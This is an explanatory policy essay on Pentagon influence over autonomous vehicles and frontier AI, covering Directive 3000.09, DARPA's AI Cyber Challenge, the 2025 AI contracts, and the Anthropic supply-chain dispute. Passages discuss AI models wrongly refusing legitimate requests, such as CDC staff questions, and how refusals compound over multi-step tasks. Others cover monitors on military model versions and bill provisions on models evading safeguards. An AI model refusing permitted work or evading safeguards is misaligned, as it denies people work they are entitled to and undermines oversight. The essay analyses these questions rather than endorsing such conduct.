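The Defense Department wrote binding rules for one kind of autonomous machine. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The directive also requires testing and, unless an exemption applies, a review by senior officials both before development and before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require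 a "human in the loop", despite a common belief that it does. That phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

The department reissued the directive in January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles, a flowchart and a new working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American troops at risk, and asked what would protect them if the department shortened testing. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing two-stage review as current policy.

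There is no sign that any civilian vehicle rule borrowed from the directive. It would have been an odd model because it mainly concerns who decides to attack a target. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as the driverless supply trucks that DARPA's races were meant to encourage. Some influence ran the other way, since the ethical principles in the 2023 version came from an advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. The directive's definitions have also come up in the recent dispute over limits on military use of AI models, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the continuing lack of a settled meaning for "autonomous weapons".

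### Did defense money supply only the methods?

It is hard to find a safety obligation for road vehicles that a defense agency wrote. There is good evidence for the half of the provisional account that credits civilian regulators, standards bodies and public accidents. Insurers had a smaller role, mostly through UL's early history and the $5 million of coverage that California required of companies testing there.

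System safety is the main exception, and a large one. After a series of accidents at missile sites in the early 1960s, the US Air Force began requiring contractors to look for hazards during design instead of waiting for accidents. The requirement became MIL-STD-882 in 1969. Engineers using the current version grade each hazard by how severe it would be and how likely it is over the system's life. A fault that could kill someone counts as a serious risk if its probability is one in 10,000, and as a medium risk if it is below one in a million. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

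Finding and ranking hazards before an accident is an obligation as well as a method, and the practice spread through civilian engineering. Carmakers grade hazards similarly under ISO 26262, their standard for electronic safety. That standard was adapted directly from a civilian one for industrial electronics, so the military influence on cars is indirect. The influence also came from buying missiles and had little to do with research grants for robots.

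The other half of the account overstates the role of defense money, because civilian funders also paid for safety research. Germany's economics ministry and its carmakers paid for PEGASUS, a project that worked out how to test automated cars against a catalog of traffic situations. Researchers at the University of York wrote a widely used guide to safety cases for machine learning with money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that grew out of the inspection of merchant ships. They published it in 2021, while DARPA was still running its Assured Autonomy program on a similar subject.

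## What budgets and contracts show about frontier AI

Defense agencies paid for work on driverless vehicles long before anyone could sell one. With frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them, the market came first. The Defense Department announced its agreements with four of the leading companies in July 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

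### The July 2025 agreements

The four companies were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office capped each agreement at $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported at the time that the department had not specified the missions.

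More details came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. The documents also cover tabletop exercises and risk forecasting, so the department was paying for advice as well as software. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement lets its engineers work alongside military commands.

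Money for prototypes counts as research funding, but in this case it was close to purchasing. The AI companies were adapting models they already sold to the public, and the department now runs tools based on the prototypes on its classified networks. By contrast, the driverless vehicle that DARPA paid Martin Marietta to build in the 1980s had no other customer. The released documents don't show that the money led any of the AI companies to train a new kind of model, although the redactions could conceal such evidence.

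### A fraction of one percent

A ceiling is the most the department may spend. According to its contract notice for OpenAI, the department committed about $2 million at the start. If it spent the full $200 million on each company over two years, each would get $100 million a year. The table compares that amount with figures the companies published in early 2026.

| Company | Yardstick | Amount | $100 million as a share |
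|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Annualized revenue, April 2026 | $30 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | Annualized revenue, as of January 2026 | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Google | Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 | About $180 billion | 0.06% |
| xAI | Funding round, January 2026 | $20 billion | 0.5% |

University robotics before 2004 probably depended far more on defense money than Anthropic does. If Carnegie Mellon's 2023 defense share of 42 percent also applied to its Robotics Institute's budget of $40 million a year in the early 2000s, defense agencies supplied about $17 million a year. That is a sixth of what one AI company could receive in a year, but as a share of the budget it is more than a hundred times Anthropic's 0.3 percent. A laboratory that lost 42 percent of its funding would have to abandon projects and lay people off, whereas a company could carry on much as before after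 a 0.3 percent loss of revenue.

The comparison leaves out some of the agreements' value. A first contract can lead to larger ones, and other government customers may take it as a sign that a product is secure. Defense contractors also buy AI models for their own work.

The Pentagon's overall plans are much larger than these agreements. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, including $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft and $1.2 billion for software that connects different machines. For fiscal 2027 it requested about $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, nearly all of it through a separate spending bill. The 2027 request is a little under a third of Alphabet's capital spending plan. But most of the money would go to drones and other military machines, so it could transform the drone industry without much effect on how companies train general-purpose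 models.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The closest current equivalent to DARPA's driving races is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the agency announced in 2023. Teams had to build software that finds and fixes security flaws in other programs without human help. DARPA offered $29.5 million in total. Seven small companies got $1 million each to take part, the seven finalists got $2 million each, and the top three shared $8.5 million. As in the 2007 race, much of the money reached teams before the final.

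The organizers inserted flaws into widely used open-source programs. Each team's system had to produce an input that triggered a flaw, then a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking anything else. Most systems combined language models with an older technique called fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find ones that crash it. Fuzzing is fast, but it can easily miss flaws that only specific inputs trigger. For example, if the faulty code runs only when an input starts with a particular four-byte sequence, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion (256⁴) chance of being right. A language model can read the code, identify the required sequence and write an input that starts with it.

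In the final, a triggering input earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, with later submissions earning less. DARPA also multiplied the points by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right half the time kept 94 percent of its points, and one that was right a fifth of the time kept 59 percent. The rule punished wild guessing but tolerated a fair number of mistakes.

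| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted flaws found | 37% | 77% |
| Inserted flaws patched | 25% | 61% |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won with about 393 points. The security firms Trail of Bits and Theori scored 219 and 211. DARPA put the average cost of a task at $152.

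The results improved greatly in a year, as they had between the first two desert races, but this time much of the improvement may have come from the AI companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for using their models, which became much better at programming between the two rounds. Rerunning the 2024 systems with the 2025 models would show how much the teams' own work had added.

Some of the competitors had also worked in the field for years. A team called Shellphish reached the finals of both this contest and a similar one that DARPA held in 2016, before modern language models.

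### Does AI bug-finding owe anything to the contest?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge influenced at least one later discovery. In the semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. Google's security researchers wrote that this inspired them to try their own AI system, Big Sleep, on SQLite, where it found a more serious flaw a few months later. But they had published the method behind Big Sleep two months before the semifinal, so the contest influenced their choice of target more than their method.

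The link to the most capable models is weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos specifically for this and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If that is right, Mythos would probably have been about as good at finding flaws without DARPA's contest. Commercial customers were already paying for better programming models, which gave AI companies a reason to improve those skills.

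DARPA may have had more effect on repair. Its competition scored a patch at three times the value of a discovery, and the finalists agreed to release their systems as open source. The volunteers who maintain free software often cannot pay for security work, so companies might have neglected their needs. DARPA's funding of legged robots similarly supported work with few paying customers. Here, the effect would be on which problems engineers worked on, and it would appear in open-source maintenance before it appeared in the models.

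### The two limits Anthropic wanted

The department has influenced safety norms much more visibly than capabilities, mainly because of a dispute with Anthropic. The fullest public account of how the dispute began is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the facts that neither side contested.

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a separate version for national security work. Its terms allowed some uses that the public version's did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of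 vetting.

In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was "not written to address", so a use could be legal even if Anthropic thought it dangerous. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

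The department held that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have "veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company to ask for an exception.

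Both positions are defensible. A manufacturer usually knows better than its customer where a new product is likely to fail, and an elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. The department's actions after the talks failed turned the dispute into a legal one.

### The designation

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company could not agree "in good conscience".

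The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying sensitive national security systems. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports connected that episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*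 (2026). Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

In the California case, Anthropic refuted the claim that it could disable Claude. It showed that it cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

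### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. This is why it won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
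| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage or other subversion | Also includes "manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | In effect, yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and broken the rules for making a designation. She accepted that the department may choose any supplier, but found its behavior inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing "we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

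That evidence counts strongly against the idea that officials expected sabotage. It counts less against a more ordinary worry about dependence, since an army can need a product and still not want to rely on its maker.

The appeals court relied on a similar worry. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. This is compatible with the evidence from California, because Anthropic can decide how the next model will behave even though it can't change the one the department installed last year.

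Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deceptive and subversive acts because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She also warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. This second objection matters most for safety norms, because every AI company shapes its models through training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any supplier that insists on a limit.

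The two courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. The majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because his demand was about that term. But other evidence supports Lin's finding. Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk had grown, and Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors went far beyond what a disagreement over one contract required.

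Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case for the government. He agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review simply by mentioning national security, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good argument for changing suppliers, but a less convincing one for stopping other companies from buying the product for civilian work.

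Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote on November 20.

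### The clause about refusals

The Intercept obtained documents that include a version of OpenAI's agreement in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline requests. The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI accepted this (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

OpenAI says the document containing the clause was an early draft from the department, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract doesn't include it. The Pentagon also denies that the clause was in the final agreement. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to a modification with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the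 clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the final contract. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral party, though the documents came from the government. OpenAI's own account establishes that the Pentagon asked for the wording, which is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, regardless of what OpenAI agreed to.

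There are ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Refusals also add up when a model works through many steps. If it wrongly refuses 1 percent of steps, the chance that it completes a 50-step task without a refusal is

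0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About four in ten tasks would stop partway through. But a single target for the refusal rate doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. To account for both, a contract would set separate targets for legitimate requests and for requests that break the law or the department's own rules.

### New suppliers and a Senate bill

The department replaced Anthropic quickly. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The department's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

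The new suppliers may have kept some limits. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost its contract over similar limits. The two companies may have used different wording, or the department may have objected mainly to who would interpret the limits. The "System Oversight" section of the February amendment might explain the difference, but the government redacted all of it. The documents that Biddle obtained on Google and xAI contain no such section.

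Congress has started to consider a different approach. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would use the Pentagon's buying power to obtain safety information. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to:

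- describe their security measures and who has access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours;
- report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behavior within seven days of finding them to be serious;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

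The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. The bill also calls for security guidance, but companies would not have to follow it. Which agreements qualified would depend largely on how officials counted the $100 million. All four 2025 agreements would qualify if officials counted their ceilings, but OpenAI's would have fallen far short if they counted only the amount committed at the start.

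### Research money, purchasing and legal power

The Pentagon has used three means of influence on AI companies, and the history of autonomous machines is a better guide to some than to others.

Research money has probably had the least effect. The patent studies found that the advantage of government-funded inventions shrank as a field matured, and frontier AI already had enormous private funding by 2025. Defense grants paid for some of its early science, including work on neural networks. But another grant to a company with $30 billion in revenue would probably add little, as DARPA funding for Waymo would in 2026, unlike its funding for Navlab in 1986. The money could still matter for work customers won't pay for, such as fixing free software, or at universities that cannot afford to train large models.

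A buyer can change a product without inventing anything. The Air Force created the early market for numerically controlled machine tools, and Skydio stopped selling drones to consumers as its military business grew. In both cases, the buyer had a large share of the market. But the Pentagon is a small customer of the leading AI companies, so it can more easily get a special version than change the main product. It has more influence over a young company that sells mostly to the military. It can also use competition among suppliers to put pressure on one of them, as Hegseth did when he told Anthropic that others had not raised its concerns.

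Of the government's forms of influence over AI companies, legal power has the least precedent in the defense research programs. DARPA could cancel the Autonomous Land Vehicle, but it didn't try to stop anyone else from doing business with Martin Marietta. Closer parallels are the export rules that treated hobbyists' autopilots as missile controllers and California's suspension of Cruise's permits. In both cases, officials could restrict a company or product they had never funded.

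Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lose it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A $2 billion loss would be ten times the full value of the 2025 agreement. A company that could fairly easily give up a $200 million contract will think harder about a limit that could also lose it civilian customers.

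The Pentagon has paid for very little of frontier AI's development, but it has tried to decide which limits a company may keep. The small share of defense money in the companies' budgets is therefore a poor guide to the department's influence on safety norms. With driverless vehicles, by contrast, it funded a lot of research and left the rules for public roads to civilian agencies.

### Do military terms reach public models?

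So far there is little sign that defense contracts directly shape the civilian versions of frontier models. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see its scores. The two versions also had different terms of use before the dispute. This shows that a company can loosen the rules for a military customer without loosening them for everyone else.

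Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 went further, requiring suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. In principle, this need not affect the public, because the military runs its own fixed copy and the company can keep changing the others. But if the military and the public used the same online service, a company that found a dangerous behavior might need permission before correcting it for anyone.

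Military contracts could also affect public models through training. The military and public versions of a model may share most of their training, which is the expensive part. If a company trained the shared model to refuse less in order to satisfy one large customer, the public version would also refuse less unless the company added the refusals back. The released contracts do not show this happening. Detecting it would require testing successive public models on the same requests and comparing any changes with the dates of the military agreements.

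Company policies may be easier to influence than models. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its public terms in 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Both changes came before the July 2025 awards, so the awards cannot have caused them. The prospect of military business may have contributed, but so may competition with China, the war in Ukraine or executives changing their minds.

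AI companies also face pressure to refuse some military demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Companies compete hard for researchers, and one that accepted every military demand might lose some of its own.
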